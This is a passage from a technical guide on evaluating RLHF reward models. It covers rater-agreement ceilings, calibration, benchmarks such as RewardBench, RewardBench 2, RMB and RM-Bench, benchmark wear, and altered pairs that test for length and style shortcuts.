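This calculation explains why a scorer can match raters more often than raters match each other: comparing two raters involves both people's mistakes, while comparing a scorer with a rater involves only one person's. Bao and colleagues report that their scorer exceeded the agreement between reviewers, but that result isn't superhuman. Under these assumptions, any scorer with t above 84% would beat an agreement rate of 73%.

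Using several raters per pair raises the ceiling on measured accuracy. If three raters are each independently right with probability 0.84, their majority is right 93% of the time. Noise in the training labels, at least when it is random, does less harm than noise in the labels used for checking. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that swapping the chosen and rejected responses in training pairs hardly changed accuracy on the evaluation set until 30–40% of the labels were wrong.

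The 84% figure assumes that every pair is equally noisy, but real pairs are not. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) includes one pair of summaries on which 22 raters split 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous. Suppose all raters agree on the winner in 46% of pairs and choose at random in the other 54%. Two raters then agree on 46% plus half of 54%, which is 73% again. No scorer can predict a random choice, so the best possible accuracy is also 73%. A scorer measured at 72% would be right on 98% of the pairs on which raters agree.

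These two cases are the extremes, so if raters judge independently and agree 73% of the time, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%. The equal-noise formula gives the upper figure.

Raters may also make the same mistakes. If most of them prefer confident-sounding answers, they will agree on wrong labels. The q estimated from their agreement rate then overstates how often they are correct, and a scorer that learns the same preference can exceed the calculated ceiling by matching their wrong labels.

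The assumption also fails when people's tastes differ. If all disagreement were random error, people would agree with their own earlier choices no more often than with other people's. In *WorldJen* (2026), a test of video generators, one person judged 750 pairs of videos twice and made the same choice on 89.7% of them, while different people agreed on 66.9%. This was only one person, who may have remembered some of the earlier choices. Still, much of the disagreement there looks like stable taste, in which case there is no single true preference for t to measure.

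Developers with several votes per pair can estimate the ceiling on accuracy more directly. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated designs, has five raters per pair and uses two ceilings. The first is the average share of raters who sided with the majority, 74.1%. This overstates agreement because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority, and even random votes would average 69%. The second ceiling assumes a model that is right on every pair with a 5–0 or 4–1 vote and guesses on the 3–2 splits. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% on its data as suspect, most likely the result of a leak or faulty labels.

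### Published accuracies

Reward models usually pick the human-preferred answer in 60% to 80% of held-out comparisons. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained a scorer on about 44,000 pairs of Reddit stories and tested it on other pairs.

| Scorer | Held-out pairs | Accuracy | Rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Judged by raters from the training groups | 72.4 ± 0.4% | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
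| Ouyang and colleagues | Judged by raters left out of training | 69.6 ± 0.9% | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| *Llama 2*, helpfulness | Meta's helpfulness pairs | 63.2% | – |
| *Llama 2*, safety | Meta's safety pairs | 64.5% | – |
| Fein and colleagues | 2,480 story pairs | 78% | – |
| Lee and colleagues | OpenAssistant conversations, four new setups | 71.2–74.8% | – |

The differences between rows say more about the pairs than about the scorers. Meta's helpfulness scorer got 63.2% on Meta's own pairs but 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. Breaking Meta's results down by how strongly the raters felt shows why an overall figure is hard to interpret:

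| Scorer and pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness scorer, helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety scorer, safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |

The helpfulness scorer that gets 63% overall would get 81% if a developer kept only the strongest preferences. Many datasets leave out ties and weak preferences before anyone measures accuracy, which raises the figure without improving the scorer. Raters in Meta's project also agreed with each other more on clearly different responses, so noisier labels explain at least part of the decline across the table. *Llama 2* argues that accuracy on the clearly different pairs matters most for improving the policy. That seems reasonable, since a wrong choice does the most harm on those pairs.

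### Margins and categories

Accuracy uses only the sign of each margin, which is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. A plot of the margins on held-out pairs usually has one broad hump, centred a little above zero. If nearly all the margins are close to zero, the scorer has barely separated the responses. A second hump well below zero suggests that some pairs have reversed labels or were judged by a different standard.

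The pairs with the most negative margins are worth reading one by one, because in these the scorer most strongly favoured the answer that people rejected. Some will be mislabelled, and others will show a consistent bias in the scorer. Bai and colleagues found three such outliers in a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and in all three the choice was between an honest admission of ignorance and a polished but misleading answer.

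Developers should also look at pairs in which both responses score highly, since a well-trained policy will mostly write such responses. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they raised the minimum score that both responses had to reach. They gave three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain fewer of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

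The mean margin is useful for following one scorer during training but not for comparing scorers. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) does not compare mean margins across models, because each model has its own scale. If the margins are roughly bell-shaped, accuracy depends on their mean divided by their spread. A mean of 0.93 with a spread of 1.6 gives 72% accuracy, and so does a mean of 9.3 with a spread of 16.

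Averages over categories can also hide large differences between them. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested five strong scorers on ETHICS, a set of moral judgements, and all got between 70% and 75% overall. INF-ORM-70B, the scorer with the highest score on RewardBench, got 97.7% on questions about virtue but 48.3% on everyday moral judgements and 42.1% on which of two situations is more pleasant.

Much of that weakness came from the test. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation, INF-ORM-70B's accuracy on the standard pleasantness pairs rose from 41.7% to 69.3%. About half of the everyday pairs joined two unrelated texts. On properly matched pairs, the model's accuracy was 39.4% with the original prompt and 99.6% with a prompt that stated the task. A bad result in one category is therefore a reason to read that category's pairs before retraining the model.

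Categories also divide the data into small groups. *DualEval* (2026) compares a proprietary and a public scorer with human votes in four domains:

| Domain | Pairs | Proprietary scorer | Public scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

If the pairs are independent, the public scorer's interval on coding runs from about 50% to 64%, so it may be little better than guessing. On mathematics, the uncertainty is about 8 points each way. But the proprietary scorer is ahead in every domain, which is stronger evidence than its lead in any one domain.

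### Calibration

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of Δ means that a rater should prefer the higher-scoring response with probability σ(Δ). A scorer is calibrated if these probabilities match what raters do, so that the pairs it gives 80% come out right 80% of the time. To check this, developers sort the pairs into bins by the probability of the higher-scoring response and count how many are right in each bin. Here are invented results for the scorer that got 360 of 500 pairs right:

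| Average probability | Pairs | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 110 | 61 | 55% |
| 65% | 100 | 63 | 63% |
| 75% | 100 | 71 | 71% |
| 85% | 100 | 81 | 81% |
| 95% | 90 | 84 | 93% |

The scorer seems slightly overconfident in the middle bins. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the probability and the share right, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

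$$
\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b-\text{average probability}_b\bigr|
$$

The calibration error here is 0.024. Even a perfectly calibrated scorer would average about 0.03 on 500 pairs in these bins, because chance makes the observed shares differ from the predicted probabilities, so the apparent overconfidence is not evidence of a fault. Measuring calibration takes more data than measuring accuracy, and Bai and colleagues held out 35% of their pairs for it instead of their usual 5%.

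Sorting the pairs by the probability of the chosen response makes every bin above 50% come out 100% right and every bin below it 0% right. This happens because, as *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* points out, the scorer is right by definition whenever that probability is above 50%. The mistake is easy to make because most datasets list the chosen response first. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure a scorer's uncertainty, avoids it by counting each pair twice, once in each order. Using the probability of the higher-scoring response, as in the table, also works.

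A calibrated scorer predicts the rater's label, which is sometimes mistaken. If every label is right with probability 0.84, the scorer should give the better answer a probability of 84% in every pair, which corresponds to a score margin of 1.66. A scorer that gave the better answer 99% would be overconfident about the labels, even if it always identified the better answer correctly.

Published scorers are mostly fairly well calibrated. Those that Bai and colleagues trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. *RewardUQ* reports calibration errors below 0.1 for scorers built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The 0.6-billion-parameter scorers mostly gave probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident when they gave probabilities further from 50%. These results somewhat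 overstate how well calibrated the scorers are, because settings with an error above 0.05 on validation data had already been excluded.

Calibration and accuracy tend to go together but are not the same. A scorer that gives every response the same score is perfectly calibrated at 50%, but it cannot rank them. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of scorers on RewardBench 2, using the probability that each of four responses is the best. The better-calibrated scorers usually had higher accuracy. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip ruins a mathematical answer, so confidence is a weaker sign that the answer is correct.

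Developers can often fix a miscalibrated scorer by dividing all its scores by one constant, fitted on held-out pairs. This changes the predicted probabilities but not the order of the responses or the accuracy.

### From symptom to fault

| Symptom | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Near 50% on all pairs, including training pairs | The scoring unit did not train or load, or the code reads the wrong token | Print the output at each token; train on 50 pairs until the scorer knows them by heart |
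| Near 50% on held-out pairs only | The scorer has memorised its training pairs, or the held-out pairs have no clear winner | Compare with rater agreement on the same pairs |
| Well below 50% | Swapped labels, a different standard behind the labels, or the wrong prompt format | Read the pairs with the most negative margins |
| High on training pairs, low on held-out pairs | Overfitting, or held-out pairs from a different source | Use fewer passes or a lower learning rate; hold out pairs from the training source |
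| Near 100% on held-out pairs | A leak, or a surface feature that gives away the winner | Search for shared prompts; score the responses without their prompts |
| Identical scores for both responses | Truncation removed the responses, the code scores a padding token, or rounding hides the difference | Count the tokens; compute the scores in 32 bits |

Accuracy near 50% is not always caused by a bug. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests scorers on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, matched in length and free of grammatical and factual errors. Standard scalar scorers got 52.7%, while generative reward models that reasoned first got 81.8%. The higher score shows that the pairs contain a learnable difference, so the scalar scorers' result reflects a gap in what they had learned and is probably not due to a mistake in the code.

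Results well below 50% also have more than one cause. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu et al.) reports that Beaver-7B, a public scorer, got only 25.4% of a cleaned set of helpfulness pairs right. Its scores are not reversed in general, because it got 87.4% of RewardBench's chat pairs right. The helpfulness result alone would suggest swapped labels, since reversing every score would raise it to 74.6%. *Llama 2* similarly reports that an outside scorer got 34.2% of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs right and 66.8% of its helpfulness pairs. That scorer probably rewards answers that help with the request, which is the wrong standard when the request is harmful.

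*Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model, describes the clearest published case of overfitting, in which the scorer's performance collapsed catastrophically on a second pass over the same data. Malik and colleagues found a second pass mostly harmless at low learning rates but damaging at 0.00002. Command A's scorer was trained at a peak rate of 0.00004 in the first stage, which may explain the collapse.

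Accuracy near 100% deserves the most suspicion because it is easily mistaken for success. If single raters labelled the pairs and agree 73% of the time, anything well above 84% needs an explanation. Accuracy can legitimately be higher on pairs labelled by a language model, since its labels are more consistent. A formatting difference between chosen and rejected answers can also raise accuracy. Wang and colleagues note that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the chosen solutions put the final answer in a box and the rejected ones put it under a heading. A scorer could rank these pairs correctly from the formatting, without checking any mathematics.

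Long prompts are a common cause of identical scores for both responses. If the software shortens texts to a fixed length by cutting from the end, a prompt that fills the limit leaves no room for either response, so the scorer receives the same text twice.

### Two scorers with the same accuracy

Suppose a developer must choose between two summarisation scorers, A and B, that each rank 360 of 500 held-out pairs correctly. The developer sorts the pairs by what was wrong with the rejected summary.

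| Rejected summary | Pairs | A right | B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a fact wrong | 100 | 92 | 55 |
| Leaves out the main point | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Sound, but raters preferred the other's wording | 300 | 188 | 225 |
| All | 500 | 360 | 360 |

B is better at predicting which wording raters like, and most of the pairs are about wording. But B is barely better than guessing when one of the summaries is false. Some of A's extra mistakes on wording may not be mistakes, since raters often disagree on such pairs.

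If the policy writes two summaries of the car post and one swaps the sisters, a system that keeps the higher-scoring summary would return the false one about 8% of the time with A and 45% of the time with B.

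## Public test sets of chosen and rejected answers

A developer's own held-out pairs come from the same prompts, raters and response-writing models as the training pairs, so they can't show how well a scorer works on other data. Laboratories also can't compare results from their own sets, because 72% on one and 78% on another may describe equally good scorers. A public test set gives every scorer the same pairs, and its labels can be more reliable. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the highest achievable accuracy on older preference test sets at 60–70% because their raters disagreed so often. They built RewardBench from pairs where a person can check why one answer is better.

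The builders of a test set have to decide which answer is right. Human votes cover matters of taste but are noisy. Verification, such as running code against tests, is more reliable but works only where a check exists. Builders can also spoil an answer on purpose, by planting a bug or telling a model to insert a false fact. This takes little effort, but scorers may detect planted faults more easily than natural ones. Malik and colleagues saw this with their factual questions, on which scorers did worst when all the wrong answers contained mistakes that models had made without being told to.

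### RewardBench

RewardBench became the most widely used test set for reward models. It has 2,985 pairs in four sections.

| Section | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Often a polished answer to a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a dangerous request, or answers a harmless one that sounds dangerous | Does the opposite |
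| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or a human-written solution | Code with bugs or a model's wrong solution |

RewardBench's original overall score also included older preference test sets at half weight. The best open scorer at publication got 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on Chat and 76.8 on Chat Hard. Chat was already too easy, since 18 of the 20 best open scorers got above 90 on it. NVIDIA's scorer for Nemotron-Cascade later reached 95.2 on RewardBench, which left little room to tell good scorers apart.

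### RewardBench 2

In 2025 Malik and colleagues released a harder successor with 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are real, previously unpublished chatbot requests. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The scorer has to give the right answer the highest score, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Source of the label |
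|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains no false statements | Two language models agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checks it |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Majority vote of model answers, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or helps as the request warrants | A language model applies a rubric, then people check |
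| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Wrong answers respond to a reworded question |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Written and checked by hand |

The Factuality domain excludes the roughly 30% of items that GPT-4o and Claude labeled differently. In the precise-instruction domain, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model, so that general writing quality doesn't decide the result. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one precise-instruction prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt.

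Ties covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A scorer earns credit if every correct answer scores above every wrong one. It earns more if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Here are invented scores from two scorers:

| Answer | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Green | 1.8 | 2.5 |
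| Violet | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Spread among correct answers | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Gap from lowest correct to wrong | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Both scorers rank every colour of the rainbow above brown, so ordinary accuracy can't distinguish them, but only A passes the test on gaps. The difference matters in reinforcement learning. Suppose the starting model gives all four answers equally often and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. The best policy under B then answers "red" 22 times as often as "violet", but "violet" only 1.8 times as often as "brown". Under A, those ratios are 1.6 and 3.7. Training with B therefore mostly reduces the variety of correct answers.

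These are some of the results that Malik and colleagues list, with two scalar scorers followed by two language models acting as judges:

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | INF-ORM, Llama 70B | LMUnit, Qwen 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 41.9 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Factuality | 84.6 | 74.1 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 86.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 |
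| Focus | 98.4 | 90.3 | 96.8 | 80.5 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 96.4 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 76.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, in which the right answer must score higher than three wrong ones. A model that scores the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent. In practice, mistakes cluster on hard prompts, so the format lowers scores by less than those 17 points, and harder questions account for the rest of the drop.

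Precise instructions are the weakest domain for all four models in the table. Most scalar scorers in the full list get between 35% and 50% there. The domain has only 160 prompts, so a result of 42% is uncertain by almost 8 points either way, and small differences mean little. Mathematics is the next weakest for the scalar scorers.

### Scalar scorers and judges in 2026

The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, from 2025, still leads the scalar models compared in *Skill-RM* (June 2026). *PoEM* (September 2026) also cites its score of 84.1 and uses it as the target in an experiment on predicting the results of reinforcement learning.

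Scores vary much more among judges that write out their reasons. In the *Skill-RM* comparison, two 32-billion-parameter models trained to reason before judging score only 70.1 and 71.0, while a model of similar size that works from written rubrics scores 82.3. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.7 with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was not trained as a judge. The model lists the differences between two answers, writes weighted criteria to fit them, and compares the answers on each criterion from −2 to 2. The system then averages the verdicts. To write the criteria, the model follows a general guideline that Jia and colleagues refined on about 2,000 separate human-labelled pairs. With their first draft of the guideline, the same judge scored 85.4.

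Much of that lead over scalar scorers comes from the size of the judge. When both methods use Qwen3-8B, the scalar Skywork model scores 78.2 on RewardBench 2 and the rubric judge 75.1. The small judge gets 92.9% in mathematics but 26.9% on precise instructions, barely above guessing. Averaged over four test sets, the judge scores 82.6 and the scalar model 77.6, with the judge's largest lead on JudgeBench, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Neither type is ahead on every test set at this size, and the scalar model takes much less compute to run because it doesn't generate text.

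Averages from different papers do not always measure the same thing. *VERA* (2026) notes that the published Ties score includes margins. A judge that only picks an answer has no margins, so its average is not comparable with the published ones if it includes Ties. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves Ties out. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each judge and reported the better result, which gives the judges a small advantage.

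A better test result also may not lead to better results in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges that reasoned before answering did better on static tests than judges that answered immediately, but they usually did worse as a source of reward in training.

### More situations and different preferences

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a scorer that does well overall also does well in each kind of situation. It has more than 18,000 pairs across 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, with prompts mainly from real conversations. The harmlessness pairs include cases where both answers are harmless but one is better. For example, a flat refusal may suit a request about violent crime, but a reply to someone who mentions self-harm should also show care.

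GPT-4 labelled the answers in RMB by writing five key features of a good answer to each prompt, then scoring every answer from 1 to 5 against them. Its preferences matched those of human annotators on 75.4% of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs, about as often as two raters usually agree. RMB also includes lists in which the scorer has to put the best answer above all the others. GPT-4o had the best overall result, with 81.5% on helpfulness pairs but 63.9% on the lists. Its lead may partly reflect similarities to GPT-4, the earlier model from the same company that labelled the data. The best scalar scorer, Starling-RM-34B, scored 71.2 overall, compared with 73.8 for GPT-4o.

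In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), the better answer depends on what the user asks for, whereas RewardBench and RMB assume that one answer is better for everyone. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers in different styles and a separate prompt to suit each one. In an item about armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise legal definition and another an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Every answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a scorer that ignores the prompt and always ranks the four answers in the same order gets exactly 50% of pairs and 25% of best-of-four choices right.

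The best of 24 tested models does not get very far above those figures:

| Model | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers (judge) | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |

The last column shows how often a model ranked all four answers identically for three wordings of the same request. This is a strict test, since swapping the two worst answers counts as a failure. The judge matches the scalar scorer's accuracy, but its rankings change far more with the wording. Language models wrote all the answers and tailored prompts. The preferences concern only style, so RMGAP does not test how scorers handle disagreements over values.

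### How a test set wears out

A public set becomes less informative once developers can train on it, even by accident. Training data may contain its prompts, as Wang and colleagues found with 42 of theirs. RewardBench took its prompts from existing evaluations, which made such overlap likely. RewardBench 2 used mostly unseen prompts, but they have been public since its release.

Tuning can make a test set less reliable even when none of its items are copied into the training data. Developers who keep whichever version of a scorer does best on RewardBench gradually fit it to the peculiarities of that set. *Beyond Rubrics* develops its evaluation instructions on 100 items from each of five RewardBench 2 domains and tests them on the rest. This keeps the test items unseen during development, but the same procedures produced both groups of items, so the result may not hold for other data.

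Malik and colleagues found signs of tuning towards the original RewardBench. They compared results on that set and the new one, both for outside scorers and for scorers they had trained themselves without tuning them to the new set. The two results were less closely correlated for the outside scorers, as one would expect if their developers had fitted them to the original set. This evidence is limited, because a group of scorers that are all good would also show a weaker correlation, even if nobody had tuned them. The correlation was 0.97 for 17 of the team's own scorers, but three of those were deliberately bad, which widened the range of scores. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.90.

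Wrong labels matter more as scorers improve. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for them by running 114 models on seven test sets. Stronger models normally choose the labelled answer more often than weaker ones, so a label is suspect when they choose it less often. A language model that reviewed the arguments on both sides judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, against 3% of the others.

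In RewardBench 2, the method flagged 21% of the precise-instruction items it analysed and 7–10% in each of the other four domains tested. Some labels are wrong because a program marks an answer as right for meeting the letter of a constraint, though it misses the point and another answer serves the user better. Other errors come from older datasets. In one item that RewardBench reused, the preferred answer on Japanese business etiquette states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Agreement among strong models doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because they can all make the same plausible mistake.

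If those rates hold for RewardBench 2, a scorer that always picked the truly better answer could lose eight to ten points on the overall average. The 90.7 that Jia and colleagues report may therefore be close to the highest score such a scorer can get.

Ordinary held-out sets also contain label errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports 191 errors in the test split of HH-RLHF that one language model confirmed. At least two of three models confirmed 118 of them, and all three confirmed 38, so the count depends heavily on how many models must confirm an error.

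Wrong labels can also reveal that a scorer fits a test set too well. Land and Bikel found that the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference test sets, against 38% for other reward models. Its training data may have included test items, its developers may have tuned it towards these sets, or it may have learned the same rules of thumb that produced the wrong labels. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data are not public. If the same rates apply to RewardBench 2, the extra agreement accounts for roughly four points of the model's 84.1. On the newer RMGAP, it got 67.99% of pairs right, two points behind the Qwen3 version, which scores about six points lower on RewardBench 2.

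## Altered pairs that test for shortcuts

A scorer can rank most pairs correctly without judging quality. Suppose the longer answer is preferred in 70% of the comparisons in a dataset. A program that only counts words then has a pairwise accuracy of 70%, as good as many published reward models. A shortcut is a surface feature that raises the score without making the response better, and length is the best-known example. Ordinary held-out pairs can't reveal this shortcut, because longer answers are preferred there as often as in the training data. A policy trained on such a scorer may learn to write longer answers without improving them.

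In OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, picking the longer of two news summaries matched the labellers' choice 62.4% of the time. Two reward models trained on Reddit posts matched it 64.8% and 66.5% of the time. The models picked the longer summary in only 60.6% and 64.7% of pairs, so they were not simply measuring length, but their accuracy alone would not have shown this.

A quick first check is to split the held-out pairs by whether the preferred answer is longer, then compare the reward model's accuracy on the two groups. A scorer that only counts words, favoring the longer answer, would get every pair right in one group and every pair wrong in the other. A large accuracy gap is a warning sign of a shortcut but not proof, because longer answers are often more complete.

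### Changing one feature at a time

Altered pairs separate a feature from the quality that usually comes with it. Developers can change one feature of a response, keep the quality fixed and compare the two scores to see whether the feature affects them. They can also compare a good answer without the feature with a worse one that has it, to see whether the effect is strong enough to outweigh quality.

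The OpenAI team used both kinds of pair in 2020. The table shows how often each of its reward models preferred the better summary.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Title of the post | The same title twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human-written summary | The same, plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

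The last row uses posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose writers aren't asking for advice. The smaller model had apparently learned to prefer summaries that end with a request for help, as many summaries of Reddit posts do. The larger model mostly avoided that mistake but was much worse at rejecting a repeated title.

The team also asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made a summary longer, the larger model preferred the new version 89.2% of the time, and other people did so 88.6% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the model preferred the new version 66.0% of the time and other people 76.2%. Without the human figures, the model's drop to 66.0% could simply reflect that the shorter edits were less of an improvement.

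Language models now do most of the rewriting, and their rewrites can change more than the intended feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by rewriting each response twice. A language model first added the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions without using the original, so both texts had traces of rewriting.

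One study tested five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness) on four scalar scorers and three language models acting as judges. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models' strongest preference was for lists. They chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The preference for lists was also the least worrying, because most people liked the lists too. The scalar scorers disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs.

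Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Some of that disagreement is noise, since a majority of three votes can easily be wrong on a close pair. The direction of the errors is better evidence of shortcuts. People were slightly less likely to prefer answers with more of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model was more likely to prefer them (+0.36).

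The training data may partly explain why the scorers disagree with people. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four scorers. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. That preference for jargon is small compared with the scorers' large disagreement with people, so the labels may not be the only cause.

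### Separating length from quality

This invented test varies both the length and the quality of answers. For each of 200 prompts, a developer writes a sound answer and a flawed one, each in a short and a padded version. The table shows how often the scorer ranks the sound answer higher.

| | Flawed answer is short | Flawed answer is long |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answer is short | 150 of 200 | 84 of 200 |
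| Sound answer is long | 188 of 200 | 148 of 200 |

When the lengths match, the scorer is right on 298 of 400 pairs, or 75%. It is right on 94% of pairs when only the sound answer is long and 42% when only the flawed one is. A scorer that ignored length would get about 75% whatever the lengths. A scorer that always preferred the longer answer would get all 200 pairs right when only the sound answer is long and none of the 200 when only the flawed one is. It would have to guess when the lengths match, so its total would be 50%, no better than chance.

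Ordinary data would make this scorer look better than it is. If the sound answer were longer in 70% of pairs and shorter in the other 30%, the scorer's accuracy would be 78%.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) applies this design to about 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is "Easy" when the right answer has the more elaborate style, "Normal" when the styles match, and "Hard" when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

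| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM, Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Skywork-Reward had the best average of nearly 40 models, but it did worse than guessing on the Hard pairs, getting 28.4% right in mathematics and 30.7% in code. The first two scorers have almost the same average, yet style changes one's accuracy by 42 points and the other's by 25. SOLAR, a chat model trained with DPO, by contrast does better when the right answer is plain. A high Hard score can therefore come from a preference for plain answers, so the gap between Easy and Hard is a better measure of bias.

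A scorer can give little weight to factual accuracy. In one example, a scorer gave 4.48 to a correct sentence explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised the score to 4.66.

Differences in length in RM-Bench partly reflect content as well as style. The short general-knowledge answers average 40 tokens, and the long wrong ones average over 400. A long answer with one planted error may contain a lot of correct material that the short one lacks, so some readers would reasonably prefer the long answer. The results for mathematics and code are more convincing, because a wrong result or a failed test is a serious fault in an answer of any length.

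### Rewording, and whether a drop is real

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changes the RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better. The changes include paraphrases, typos, extra spaces around punctuation and renamed variables in code. It applies most of them to both answers alike, so even a change that makes the text worse shouldn't reverse the ranking.

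In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, only the correct answer is in a box. One altered version boxes the wrong answer instead, and one scorer's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% on it. The scorer had been relying partly on the box, since its accuracy would have fallen close to zero if it had used nothing else.

All ten models tested, seven scalar and three generative, lost accuracy. The scalar model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. Some of the changes are more extreme than anything a scorer would normally receive, such as encoding the prompt by shifting every letter 13 places. The losses from paraphrases and typing errors are more relevant to ordinary use.

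Small drops can also be chance. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, provide a significance test for them. For each pair, they take the probability σ(Δ) that the scorer gives to the preferred answer, where Δ is the margin, and subtract the probability after the alteration. With n pairs and falls d₁ to dₙ, they compute

$$
e=\frac{\operatorname{mean}(d)}{\operatorname{std}(d)},\qquad t=e\sqrt{n}
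$$

The effect size e measures the average fall relative to how much the falls vary. If the alteration had no systematic effect, each fall would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs of the falls at random, recomputes t, and repeats this B times. If c of the recomputed values are at least as large as the original t, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).

Suppose the probability falls by 0.04 on average over 100 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Then e is 0.25 and t is 2.5. Random signs would produce a t at least this large less than 1% of the time. The fall is real, although four percentage points may reverse few rankings. Ten independent tests of this kind at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, so Zang and colleagues also correct for the number of tests.

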